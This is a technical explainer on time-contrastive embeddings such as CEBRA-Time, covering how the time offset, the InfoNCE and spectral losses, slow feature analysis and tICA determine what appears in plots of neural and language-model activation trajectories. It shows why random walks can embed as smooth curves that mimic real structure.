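# The time offset in time-contrastive embeddings, and why autocorrelated sequences embed as smooth curves

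## What is a time-contrastive embedding, and what does the time offset set?

A time-contrastive embedding represents each sample of a sequence as a point in a few dimensions. An encoder, usually a small neural network, is trained to place samples a fixed number of steps apart close together and samples from elsewhere further away. That fixed number of steps is the time offset, written Δ. Neuroscientists developed the best-known version for recordings of brain cells, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have since adopted it.

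Researchers apply time-contrastive encoders to language models mostly for practical reasons. A language model produces a vector of several thousand numbers, its activations, at every token it reads or writes, and the sequence of these vectors over a text is an activation trajectory. A path through thousands of dimensions can't be viewed directly and is hard to model. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) works in a low-dimensional subspace partly because fitting a random walk in 2,048 dimensions is often infeasible. A time-contrastive encoder reduces the number of dimensions and also uses the order of the vectors, which standard methods such as principal component analysis ignore. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained one to look for lasting stages in a model's reasoning. They used a single activation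 vector per sentence, with neighbouring sentences as the pairs to pull together.

Plotted in three dimensions, such an embedding can show the trajectory as a clean curve, but so can the embedding of a random walk under the same procedure, even though a random walk has no orderly series of states. The curve alone is therefore not evidence that the model passes through such a series. *Manifold learning for fMRI time-varying functional connectivity* reports a closely parallel result in brain imaging. The researchers scrambled their brain recordings so that nothing meaningful about the brain remained, then cut the result into overlapping windows, which made neighbouring windows resemble each other. The embedding methods they tried, none of them contrastive, placed neighbouring windows side by side. Because each task the volunteers performed filled 91 windows in a row, the plots could give the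 impression of having recovered the tasks, when they had recovered only the passage of time. The embeddings of the scrambled data never brought together windows from separate blocks of a task, as the embeddings of the real data did.

### Autocorrelation and the random walk

A sequence is a list of samples in order, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. A sample may be a single number, such as the outdoor temperature at each hour, or a vector, such as a model's activations at each token. The autocorrelation of a sequence is its correlation with itself some steps later. For a sequence of numbers with a constant mean μ and variance σ², the autocorrelation at lag Δ is

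$$r(\Delta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x_t-\mu)(x_{t+\Delta}-\mu)\right]}{\sigma^2}.$$

For vectors, a dot product replaces the product in the numerator, and the total variance replaces σ². Hourly temperatures have an autocorrelation near 1 at a lag of one hour, while successive rolls of a die have an autocorrelation of 0 at every lag except 0.

The correlation time is the number of steps over which autocorrelation falls by a factor of e, to about 37% of its starting value. If the autocorrelation of a temperature record falls from 1 to 0.37 in six hours, its correlation time is six hours.

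Two artificial sequences will serve as test cases throughout. A random walk adds an independent random step to the previous value each time. A gambler's running total in a fair coin-tossing game is one. An AR(1) process does the same but with a pull back towards its mean, like a weight on a spring that random gusts keep knocking about. With the mean set to zero, its rule is

$$x_{t+1} = \rho\,x_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

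where ε is the random step and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Its autocorrelation at lag Δ is ρ to the power Δ, so its correlation time is −1/ln ρ: about 9.5 steps for ρ = 0.9 and about 99.5 steps for ρ = 0.99.

Setting ρ = 1 removes the pull and gives back the random walk. The formula for r(Δ) no longer applies, because the variance of a walk grows without limit, but a walk that starts at zero still has a correlation of √(s/t) between step s and a later step t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,010 the correlation is 0.995, against 0.35 for an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.9 over the same ten steps. The walk's position at step 1,000 therefore strongly predicts its position ten steps later, even though the direction of each step is random.

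### One step of training

For an activation trajectory of 10,000 vectors, one per token, with Δ = 10, a training step begins by drawing a random time, say t = 4,200. The vector at that time is the reference, and the vector at 4,210 is the positive. Together they form a positive pair. The vectors at a few hundred more times, drawn at random from the whole trajectory, are the negatives. The encoder maps each of these vectors to a point in the embedding, and the loss measures how well the points are arranged.

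Training does this for many references at once. The code published with *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) takes equal numbers of references, positives and negatives, and compares each reference with its own positive and with every negative. In a batch of 512, therefore, 512 comparisons pull embeddings together and 262,144 push them apart.

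Most often the encoder's last operation divides its output by its length, so that every point lies on a sphere of radius 1. The similarity of two points z and z′ is then their dot product, which is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for points that coincide, 0 for points at right angles, −1 for opposite points. Dividing this by a constant τ, the temperature, gives the score:

$$s(z,z') = \frac{z^{\top}z'}{\tau}.$$

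The loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced as a guessing game. Given a reference and a set of samples, one of which truly came k steps later, pick that one. The loss is the usual penalty for a wrong or hesitant guess in a classification problem. In the variant of Schneider and colleagues, with n negatives, it reads

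$$L = -\,s(z_t,\,z_{t+\Delta}) \;+\; \log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,s(z_t,\,z_i)},$$

averaged over references. (The original version also counts the positive in the sum, which matters little when n is large.)

The first term, attraction, falls as the reference and its positive move together. On its own, it would have a useless solution in which the encoder sends every sample to the same point, so that all positive pairs match perfectly. The second term, repulsion, falls as the negatives move away from the reference. If all points coincide and τ = 1, the attraction term is at its minimum of −1, but the repulsion term is log n + 1, so the loss is log n. Any encoder that gives every pair the same score has the same loss. Schneider and colleagues therefore use log n as the baseline and measure a model's fit by how far its loss is below it.

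*Using CEBRA-Time to Identify Latent Embeddings*, from the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, gives these numbers for the activity of 41 neurons, recorded at about 127,000 moments while a mouse watched films. With n = 512 and τ = 1, the baseline is 6.24. The first run printed there ended with an attraction term of −0.73, a repulsion term of 6.36 and a total of 5.63. Since τ is 1, the attraction term is minus the average cosine between the two members of a positive pair, so a typical pair ended up about 43 degrees apart on the sphere, which is much closer than chance but still well separated.

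Differentiating the loss shows that a training step moves the reference towards its positive and away from a weighted average of the negatives, with weights proportional to e to the power of the score. The nearest negatives therefore have the largest weights, and the size of the difference depends on the temperature τ. At τ = 1 the scores run from −1 to 1, so the closest possible negative weighs about 7 times as much as the furthest. At τ = 0.1 they run from −10 to 10, and the ratio is nearly 500 million, so only close neighbours have any real effect. According to the usage guide for CEBRA, the software that Schneider and colleagues released with their paper, the temperature changes the look of a plot more than any other setting, with values around 0.1 spreading the points out and values above 1 concentrating them.

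The encoder receives the samples but not their times. Their order affects training only through the choice of pairs, and for a given sequence, Δ determines which pairs the loss pulls together. Negatives drawn at random are rarely close to the reference in time. In the example of 10,000 tokens, about one of 512 negatives will lie within ten steps of the reference. After long training with many negatives, the scores approach (up to a constant for each reference) the logarithm of how much more likely a sample is to occur Δ steps after the reference than at a random time.

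### CEBRA-Time and its offset setting

Most people do this with CEBRA, a free Python library whose name stands for "Consistent EmBeddings of high-dimensional Recordings using Auxiliary variables". It can choose positive pairs using labels, such as an animal's position, or using time alone. The time-only mode, CEBRA-Time, follows the procedure above.

Schneider and colleagues tested CEBRA-Time on recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region that tracks location, in four rats running back and forth on a 1.6-metre track. CEBRA-Time received only the neurons' activity, and it produced a closed loop much like the one the label-guided mode produced when it also had the rats' positions. This is good evidence that the loop reflects real structure, because the researchers knew where each rat was at every moment and could compare the loop with the track. People who embed a language model's activations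 seldom have a similar record to check the embedding against.

In CEBRA, the setting for Δ is `time_offsets`, which the reference page says defaults to 1 and accepts one number or several. If it is given several, such as 1, 10 and 100, the program picks one with equal chance for each positive pair, so the loss covers all three time scales. This applies only when `conditional`, which selects the rule for drawing positives, is "time". Under "time_delta", the program looks up how much the labels tend to change over the given number of steps and picks as positive a sample whose label differs from the reference's by such an amount. Under the third rule, "delta", `time_offsets` has no effect.

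Van den Oord and colleagues also used several offsets together, but made a separate prediction for each. They argued for predicting further ahead because a model can predict the next step from local smoothness alone, whereas samples far apart share much less, and what they do share tends to change slowly, like a speaker's intonation or a book's plot. In their test on recorded speech, where one step was 10 milliseconds, a simple classifier using the learned features identified the speech sound correctly 28.5% of the time when training had covered 2 steps ahead, 64.6% with 12 steps and 63.8% with 16. CEBRA's usage guide likewise says that a larger offset makes the task harder and, "within a range", the representation better, but it does not specify the range.

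The offset counts samples, so the span it covers depends on what a sample is. For the rats, Schneider and colleagues set Δ to 10 samples of 25 milliseconds each, or a quarter of a second. The offsets of 10 and 20 that the Allen Institute tried come to about a third and two thirds of a second. For Harrasse and colleagues, one step is a whole sentence. An offset of 10 is still a common choice. *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*, for instance, uses it for time-only CEBRA on simulated recurrent networks. Other researchers try several values. *Dynamical Modeling of Behaviorally Relevant Spatiotemporal Patterns in Neural Imaging Data* (2025) compares offsets of 5, 10 and 20 on one kind of brain imaging and 3, 5 and 10 on another, and keeps the model that performed best.

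That study measured performance by how well the embedding predicted behaviour or brain activity, which is a reasonable test. CEBRA's usage guide has a looser test for a first exploration. It suggests varying the encoder, the offset and the number of dimensions, and says "You want to see clear structure in the 3D plot". This advice is risky because the method can produce a clear curve from a random walk.

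### The other "offset"

CEBRA also uses "offset" for the width of an encoder's input window, or receptive field. Its ready-made encoders have names such as `offset1-model`, `offset10-model` and `offset40-model-4x-subsample`, where the number after "offset" is this width. CEBRA's *Models and Criteria* page describes `offset10-model` as an encoder with a receptive field of 10 samples, so each point it produces summarises ten consecutive samples, whatever the value of Δ.

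The model's window length and the time offset are easy to confuse because people often set them to the same value. Schneider and colleagues used `offset10-model` with `time_offsets=10` for the rats. *Deep neurobehavioral phenotyping uncovers neural fingerprints of locomotor deficits in Parkinson's disease* used the label-guided mode with an "offset200-model", which has a window of 200 samples (one second of data), and also set `time_offsets` to 200.

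CEBRA's developers recommend making Δ larger than the window in time-only training, probably because overlapping windows share samples. With a window of 10 and Δ = 1, the two members of a positive pair share nine of their ten raw samples, so they would look alike even if the sequence were noise with no autocorrelation. An encoder that only averaged its window would turn such noise into an output with an autocorrelation of 0.9 at a lag of one step. At Δ = 10 the two windows no longer overlap, so any similarity between them must come from the data. The default model, `offset1-model`, avoids this problem because each point in the plot represents a single activation vector.

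## What does the loss reward when positive pairs are a fixed number of steps apart?

The InfoNCE score is based on how likely a sample is Δ steps after the reference, divided by how likely it is at a random time. Training can extract only this ratio and how often each sample occurs from a sequence.

For example, suppose a sequence has two states, A and B, and switches between them with probability 0.05 at each step, so that over a long run it spends half its time in each. Ten steps after an A, it is in A with probability 0.67 and in B with probability 0.33, whereas at a random time each has probability 0.5. With Δ = 10, the ratio is therefore 1.35 for two As and 0.65 for an A and a B. The best scores are the logarithms of these ratios, 0.30 and −0.43.

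### The best possible score

Van den Oord and colleagues derived this optimum from Bayes' rule. Take a reference x and N candidates, one of which came Δ steps after x while the rest came from random times. Write p_Δ(x′|x) for the probability that x′ comes Δ steps after x, and p(x′) for its probability at a random time. If candidate i is the positive, the probability of the whole set is p_Δ(xᵢ|x) times the product of p(xⱼ) over all the other candidates. Dividing by the sum of this expression over every possible i, and cancelling what the terms have in common, gives

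$$P(i \text{ is the positive}) = \frac{p_\Delta(x_i|x)/p(x_i)}{\sum_{j} p_\Delta(x_j|x)/p(x_j)}.$$

The encoder's guess has the same form, with e to the power of the score in place of each ratio. A classification loss is lowest when the guessed probabilities match the true ones, so the best score is

$$s^*(x,x') = \log\frac{p_\Delta(x'|x)}{p(x')} + c(x).$$

The term c(x) can be any function of the reference alone, since it adds the same amount to every candidate's score and cancels. The optimum doesn't depend on the number of negatives.

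Substituting s* into CEBRA's loss gives log n minus the mutual information between samples Δ steps apart, which measures how much knowing one sample reduces uncertainty about the other. In the two-state example at Δ = 10, the mutual information is only 0.06 nats, so no encoder could bring the loss more than 0.06 below the baseline of log n. In the Allen Institute's run on mouse neurons, the loss ended 0.61 below the baseline. Unless the encoder overfitted, samples one offset apart in that recording shared at least about 0.6 nats of information, or 0.9 bits.

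Whatever fails to last for Δ steps cancels from the ratio. Suppose an activation vector has two independent parts, u, which changes slowly, and v, which is fresh noise at every token. Then

$$\frac{p_\Delta(u',v'|u,v)}{p(u',v')} = \frac{p_\Delta(u'|u)\,p(v')}{p(u')\,p(v')} = \frac{p_\Delta(u'|u)}{p(u')},$$

and v has no effect on the best score, even if it makes up 99% of the variance. Principal component analysis would put v on the first axes of the plot. A time-contrastive encoder with the best score ignores v and keeps u, whether u is the topic of the text or a meaningless drift.

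### The spectral contrastive loss

Three outputs per sample are rarely enough to reproduce the whole ratio, so an actual encoder can only approximate it. The best approximation is hard to work out for InfoNCE. It has an exact solution for a close relative, the spectral contrastive loss, which HaoChen, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021) to explain contrastive training on images:

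$$L(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\right)^2\right].$$

Here f is the encoder, x⁺ is the positive and x⁻ is a sample from a random time. As before, one term attracts and the other repels, but this repulsion pushes the embeddings of random pairs towards right angles.

The dot product is the same in either order, so the loss depends only on how often two samples occur Δ steps apart in either order. Write π(x,x′) for the average of the two orders' probabilities, and k(x,x′) for π(x,x′)/(p(x)p(x′)), which is the ratio from before with the direction of time averaged out. Writing the expectations as sums and completing the square gives

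$$L(f) = \sum_{x,x'} p(x)\,p(x')\left(k(x,x') - f(x)\cdot f(x')\right)^2 - \text{constant}.$$

Training with this loss is therefore a least-squares fit. The embedding's dot products should match k as closely as d outputs allow, and errors on common samples count more than errors on rare ones.

The answer comes from the lag operator, which maps a function g of the current sample to its expected value Δ steps later:

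$$(T_\Delta g)(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[g(x_{t+\Delta})\,|\,x_t = x\right].$$

In the two-state example, let g be +1 in state A and −1 in state B. The expected value of g ten steps after an A is 0.67 − 0.33, or about 0.35, and ten steps after a B it is about −0.35. The lag operator therefore multiplies g by about 0.35, so g is an eigenfunction with that eigenvalue.

The symmetrised lag operator averages the expected value Δ steps ahead with the expected value Δ steps back. It has eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … that lie between −1 and 1. The eigenfunctions are orthogonal to each other, and each can have a mean square of 1. In terms of these,

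$$k(x,x') = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\varphi_i(x)\,\varphi_i(x').$$

By a classical theorem on approximating matrices, due to Eckart, Young and Mirsky, the best least-squares fit with d terms keeps the d largest eigenvalues, provided they are positive. The dot products then match if each function takes the square root of its eigenvalue as its scale:

$$f(x) = R\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\varphi_1(x),\;\ldots,\;\sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\varphi_d(x)\right).$$

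R can be any rotation or reflection, because neither changes a dot product. The individual axes of such a plot therefore have no meaning.

One of these functions is a constant, which can't distinguish one state from another. A constant has the same expected value at every offset, so it is always an eigenfunction, with the largest possible eigenvalue, 1. It takes up one of the d outputs, so the points of a three-dimensional spectral embedding all lie in a plane at distance 1 from the origin. Two outputs are enough to fit the two-state sequence perfectly. State A maps to (1, 0.59) and state B to (1, −0.59), where 0.59 is the square root of 0.35. The dot products are 1.35 for matching states and 0.65 for different states, equal to the ratios computed above.

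The condition that the eigenvalues be positive matters more for sequences than for images. HaoChen and colleagues formed each positive pair from two altered copies of one picture. Pairs with a common source can't produce negative eigenvalues, but pairs taken along a sequence can. If a sequence alternates between high and low values, the function that separates high from low has an eigenvalue near −1 at Δ = 1. The next value is then almost perfectly predictable, but no dot product between two outputs of the same encoder can fit this pattern. At Δ = 2 the eigenvalue is near 1, and the dot product can fit the pattern easily.

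HaoChen, Wei and colleagues showed in a follow-up, *Beyond Separability* (2022), that the spectral loss equals, up to a constant, the mean squared distance between the members of a positive pair plus a penalty. The penalty is zero when the outputs are orthogonal and each has a mean square of 1. In this form the loss closely resembles slow feature analysis.

### How much of this holds for InfoNCE

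CEBRA trains with InfoNCE, which has the same minimum as the spectral loss when similarity is defined suitably for each. Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022) proved this in *Contrastive Learning Can Find an Optimal Basis for Approximately View-Invariant Functions*. They defined similarity as the dot product for the spectral loss and as e to the power of the score for InfoNCE. Both losses, and a third, logistic loss, are then minimized when the similarity equals the ratio k (up to a constant factor for InfoNCE). They also proved that kernel principal component analysis, a standard method for turning a table of similarities into coordinates, converts k into the eigenfunctions scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues. The spectral loss gives these coordinates directly.

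The proof finds the minimum over all possible similarity functions, including ones that no encoder of a given size can produce. To test this in practice, Johnson and colleagues trained encoders on two artificial tasks where they could calculate k exactly. One used points on a grid under overlapping rectangles, and the other used handwritten digits with most pixels missing. With enough tuning, several losses and encoder designs recovered the eigenfunctions well. The match got worse when they reduced the number of outputs or, for dot-product similarities, forced every output vector to the same length. It also got worse when the two members of a positive pair were very alike, so that many eigenvalues were close to 1.

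A typical CEBRA plot of an activation trajectory uses three output dimensions and unit-length vectors, and at a small offset its positive pairs are nearly identical. I therefore think the eigenfunctions are a good guide to which properties of the sequence appear in the plot, but not to its exact shape.

The InfoNCE and spectral losses produce embeddings of different shapes. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared an InfoNCE encoder with a spectral one in an idealised model with finitely many samples and no limit on training data. They proved that the two encoders rank all distances between samples in the same order but give them different values. A squared distance D in the InfoNCE embedding becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2τ)) in the spectral one, where τ is the temperature. At τ = 0.1, squared distances of 0.5 and 4 become 1.84 and 2.00, so the spectral embedding barely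 distinguishes large distances from very large ones.

The two-state sequence shows the same effect. At Δ = 10, the spectral loss places A and B 61 degrees apart, measured from the origin. For the same data, InfoNCE on the unit sphere places them 74 degrees apart at τ = 1 and 22 degrees apart at τ = 0.1. Even the agreement on order may not hold outside the idealised model, since Shi and colleagues' experiments on trained networks contradicted several of their theoretical predictions.

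The theory is simplest for encoders whose outputs have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlation with each other. For these, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that minimising the squared distance between positives gives exactly the leading eigenfunctions of the positive-pair distribution. Requiring a mean of zero removes the constant function, so every output carries information. The solution is unique up to rotation if there is a gap between the eigenvalues of the last eigenfunction that fits into the embedding and the first that doesn't. Without a gap, the choice of function for the last axis is arbitrary, so two training runs can differ there and both be correct.

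Balestriero and LeCun also bounded how far the embedding can move when the positive pairs change. The bound is proportional to the change in the pair distribution divided by the gap. In 300 randomly generated test cases, the embedding never moved more than 18% of the bound.

All of these results assume an encoder flexible enough to compute the eigenfunctions. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) proves that, under suitable conditions, a more limited encoder recovers the groupings it can compute but not others that are just as strong in the data. For example, a linear encoder can miss a slow variable that depends on the product of two activations. So when a slow variable doesn't appear in a plot, that is weak evidence that it is absent from the activations.

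### The same functions at every offset

So far the eigenfunctions belong to one value of Δ. They are the same for every Δ if the sequence meets three conditions:

- It is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time.
- It is Markov, meaning that the current sample contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future.
- It is reversible, meaning that its statistics are the same forwards and backwards.

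For a stationary Markov process, forecasting five steps ahead and then another five is the same as forecasting ten steps ahead. *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric for operator representations of dynamical systems* (2025) gives the general rule, that the operators for t and s steps combine into the operator for t + s steps. The lag operator for Δ steps is therefore the one-step operator applied Δ times. If one step multiplies a function φ by λ, Δ steps multiply it by λ to the power Δ:

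$$T_1\varphi = \lambda\varphi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T_\Delta\varphi = \lambda^\Delta\varphi.$$

For a reversible process, the forward and backward operators are equal, so symmetrising changes nothing and the rule applies directly to what the spectral loss recovers. If the eigenvalues are positive, their order also stays the same. A larger Δ then shrinks the faster functions relative to the slower ones but adds no new ones. The mean squared change of an eigenfunction over Δ steps is 2 − 2λ^Δ, by a formula that Johnson and colleagues give for any positive pairs.

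The rule also gives each function a time scale of −1/ln λ steps, which doesn't depend on the offset. Turri, Bonati and colleagues (2025) used this in *Self-Supervised Evolution Operator Learning for High-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* to study a simulation of a small protein, Trp-Cage, folding and unfolding. They trained an encoder on pairs of successive snapshots with a version of the spectral loss. The slowest function had a time scale of about 2.5 microseconds. It closely followed the protein's distance from its folded shape, a physical meaning that the researchers could check against the positions of the atoms.

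### What fails for activation trajectories

Activation trajectories probably violate all three conditions. A text has a beginning and an end, and its subject changes along the way, so there is little reason to expect stationary statistics. The Markov condition is doubtful because a language model computes each token's activations partly from those of earlier tokens, and one layer's vector for a single token may not contain all the information that affects later activations. Turri and colleagues describe the standard remedy of redefining each sample as a stretch of recent history. Widening CEBRA's input window partly does this.

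Reversibility is the least plausible of the three assumptions, since text read backwards is not ordinary text. Because CEBRA's score is the same in both directions, a sequence and its reversal have the same optimal embedding, so the shape of the curve can't show which way time runs.

The λ^Δ rule then breaks down for cycles. *Geometric Dictionary Learning of Dynamical Systems with Optimal Transport* (2026) describes processes with components that oscillate as they decay, each with its own time scale and frequency. For a noisy cycle that decays by a factor ρ and turns through an angle ω per step, averaging over forward and backward in time gives the eigenvalue ρ^Δ cos(ωΔ). If the cycle takes 40 steps, this eigenvalue is zero at Δ = 10, so the loss does not reward encoding the cycle's fundamental frequency at all. At Δ = 40 the eigenvalue is ρ^40, so the loss rewards encoding it again, and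 only the noise weakens that reward.

Other scores keep the direction of time. Van den Oord and colleagues put a learned matrix between the two vectors of the dot product, with a separate matrix for each offset. Turri and colleagues also use a learned matrix. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding mathematical choice between the eigenvectors of a symmetrised transition matrix and the singular value decomposition of the original matrix. The decomposition gives one set of functions for the present and another for the future.

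A stationary sequence that is neither Markov nor reversible still has a symmetrised lag operator at each offset Δ, and the spectral loss still recovers that operator's leading eigenfunctions. However, they are no longer guaranteed to be the same functions at another offset. For a single long trajectory that isn't stationary, averages over its whole length can replace the probabilities, with small errors at the two ends.

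A more basic difficulty is that an activation vector with thousands of dimensions is unlikely to occur twice in a single trajectory, so the data contain only one example of what follows each vector. A flexible encoder can then fit that particular path instead of any general law behind it. Determinism causes a related problem. Turri and colleagues warn that the link between the spectral loss and the lag operator requires the squares of the operator's singular values to have a finite sum, a condition that deterministic systems often fail to meet.

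### The AR(1) process, worked in full

For an AR(1) process with Gaussian steps, every quantity above has an exact formula. Scale the process to mean 0 and variance 1, and write r for its autocorrelation at the chosen offset, ρ^Δ. Given x now, the value y that comes Δ steps later has a normal distribution with mean rx and variance 1 − r². At a random time, y has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing the first density by the second and taking the logarithm gives

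$$\log\frac{p_\Delta(y|x)}{p(y)} = \frac{r\,xy}{1-r^2} \;-\; \frac{r^2 y^2}{2(1-r^2)} \;-\; \frac{r^2 x^2}{2(1-r^2)} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-r^2).$$

The first term raises the score when x and y lie on the same side of the mean and lowers it when they lie on opposite sides. Its weight grows without limit as r approaches 1, so at a small offset the best score differs sharply between values that are close together. The second term lowers the scores of extreme candidates, which would be too high with the first term alone. InfoNCE can absorb the third term into c(x) because it depends only on the reference, and it can also absorb the last term, a constant equal to the mutual information.

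With ρ = 0.9 and Δ = 10, r is 0.35. For a reference at x = 1, the expected value ten steps later is 0.35, but the score is highest for a candidate at x/r, or 2.87. Values near 2.87 are very rare at random times, so a candidate with such a value is more likely to be the positive than one with a common value near 0.35.

The eigenfunctions are the Hermite polynomials, a standard family that begins 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. For x² − 1 the check takes one line. The expected value of y² is its variance plus its squared mean, so

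$$\mathbb{E}\left[y^2 - 1\,|\,x\right] = (1-r^2) + r^2x^2 - 1 = r^2(x^2-1).$$

The eigenvalues of all the Hermite polynomials follow from the function e^(uy − u²/2). In its expansion in powers of u, the coefficient of u^k is the Hermite polynomial of degree k divided by k!. The function's expected value given x is e^(urx − u²r²/2), which is the same function of x with ur in place of u. Comparing the coefficients of u^k shows that the polynomial of degree k has the eigenvalue r^k, or ρ^(kΔ). The λ^Δ rule therefore holds exactly, with one-step eigenvalues 1, ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on.

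With three outputs, the spectral embedding of the process is, up to rotation,

$$f(x) = \left(1,\;\; \sqrt{r}\,x,\;\; \frac{r\,(x^2-1)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

which is a parabola. The process has only one variable, and the third coordinate is a function of the second. As x wanders up and down, its point slides back and forth along the same curve. InfoNCE on the unit sphere can only approximate the corresponding score, because a cosine divided by τ has an upper limit and the term in xy has none.

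The two-state sequence has the same autocorrelation as this process at every lag, 0.9^Δ, but its optimal embedding is two points. In both cases, the autocorrelation determines the eigenvalue of the slowest function. The values that function can take determine whether the embedding is a curve or a pair of points.

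## How close is this to slow feature analysis?

Slow feature analysis (SFA) is an older method that searches directly for the functions of a sequence that change most slowly, without negatives or a guessing task. Van den Oord and colleagues drew the connection when they wrote that contrastive predictive coding, the method for which they introduced InfoNCE, extracts "slow features".

Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, uses vision to motivate the idea. A single retinal receptor's response changes with every small eye movement, while the objects in view change over several seconds. A function of the receptors' signals that changes slowly, but is not constant, is therefore likely to describe the objects.

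Given a sequence of samples x_t, SFA looks for functions g₁, g₂ and so on whose outputs y_j(t) = g_j(x_t) change as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[(y_j(t+1)-y_j(t))^2\right]$$

subject to

$$\mathbb{E}[y_j]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[y_j^2]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[y_i\,y_j]=0\;\text{ for } i<j.$$

The averages are over time. The quantity to minimise is the slowness value, which is low for slow outputs. Without the first two constraints, a constant output would minimise it, and halving any output would halve its changes. Without the third, every output would be a copy of the slowest one.

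Replacing one step by Δ and expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y(t+\Delta)-y(t))^2\right] = 1 + 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[y(t)\,y(t+\Delta)\right] = 2 - 2\,r_y(\Delta),$$

where r_y is the autocorrelation of the output. (Each 1 is the unit variance, ignoring a small error at the ends of the sequence.) The slowest output is therefore the one with the highest autocorrelation at lag Δ. Blaschke, Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *What Is the Relation Between Slow Feature Analysis and Independent Component Analysis?*, derived this for one step, and Seabrook and Wiskott (2024), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, discuss longer lags. The slowness value is near 0 for a very slow output, 2 for noise and 4 for an output that alternates between 1 and −1 when Δ is odd.

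Balestriero and LeCun solved this problem for flexible encoders, so SFA at lag Δ extracts the same eigenfunctions as spectral training at offset Δ, except for the constant eigenfunction.

### Linear encoders and tICA

For a linear output y = wᵀx, with the mean of x already subtracted, the problem has an exact solution that needs no gradient training. Let C₀ be the covariance matrix of the samples and C_Δ the covariance between samples Δ steps apart, averaged with its transpose. The output has variance wᵀC₀w and lagged covariance wᵀC_Δw. Maximising the second while holding the first at 1 gives a generalised eigenvalue problem:

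$$C_\Delta\,w = \lambda\,C_0\,w.$$

The eigenvalue λ is the output's autocorrelation at lag Δ. Researchers in molecular simulation call this method time-lagged independent component analysis, or tICA. In *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction*, Pérez-Hernández, Paul and colleagues (2013) first whiten the data by applying principal component analysis and rescaling every component to variance 1. They then compute the lagged covariance matrix of the whitened data and take its leading eigenvectors.

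In their simulation of a short fluorescent peptide, the largest motion, opening and closing, is fairly fast, and the slowest rearrangements are small, so speed and size need separate treatment. A model built on the first four principal components missed all three of the slowest processes. A model built on a single tICA coordinate found the slowest one and gave a time scale of 20 to 25 nanoseconds, close to the roughly 25 they expected.

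Pérez-Hernández and colleagues also use a variational principle for reversible dynamics. No function with mean 0 and variance 1 can have a higher autocorrelation than the slowest true eigenfunction. A linear method can usually only approximate that eigenfunction, so it tends to underestimate the slowest time scale. The same limit applies to a neural encoder, as long as it has not overfitted.

The "independent component" in the name comes from signal separation. Independent component analysis (ICA) is meant to recover separate sources from mixtures, such as two voices from two microphones. Its second-order form uses only correlations, and its goal is outputs that are uncorrelated with each other, both at the same moment and after a delay. Blaschke and colleagues proved that linear SFA is equivalent to this form of ICA with a delay of one step. After whitening, both methods only need to find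 a rotation. ICA uses the rotation that removes the off-diagonal entries of the lagged correlation matrix, and the eigenvectors used in SFA define the same rotation. SFA also sorts the outputs by speed.

The resulting "independent" signals can still depend on each other. Blaschke and colleagues give the example of a sine and a cosine of the same angle. Each predicts the other perfectly a quarter of a cycle later, but averaging forward and backward in time cancels this relation, so the method treats them as separate signals. Two axes of a tICA plot can therefore belong to one rotating process.

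### Attraction as slowness, repulsion as the constraints

In the spectral loss, the attraction term contains SFA's objective. Expanding the squared distance between the members of a positive pair gives

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|^2.$$

The first part is the mean squared change over Δ steps, summed over the outputs. The second part rewards large outputs, so something has to stop them from growing.

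The repulsion term does this. Because a reference and its negative are independent draws,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\right] = \left\|\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)f(x)^{\top}\right]\right\|^2 = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[f_i^2]^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]^2,$$

where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The first sum limits the size of each output, as SFA's variance constraint does. The second penalises outputs that duplicate each other, as the decorrelation constraint does. With three outputs, all the pushing apart of individual samples comes down to six averages: three mean squares and three products of different outputs.

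Adding the two terms and completing the square gives the form of the loss in *Beyond Separability*, slowness plus a penalty for violating SFA's constraints on variance and correlation:

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2 + \left\|\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)f(x)^{\top}\right]-I\right\|^2 - d,$$

where I is the identity matrix and d the number of outputs.

Researchers working on video made the same substitution before CEBRA. *Slow and steady feature analysis* (2015) points out that mapping every frame to zero minimises a slowness loss on its own, and avoids this useless solution by pushing apart frames that are not neighbours, up to a set margin. *Learning to See by Moving* (2015) calls a loss of this type a "contrastive loss formulation of SFA". In that loss, positive pairs are frames at most a certain time apart, whereas in CEBRA-Time they are exactly Δ apart.

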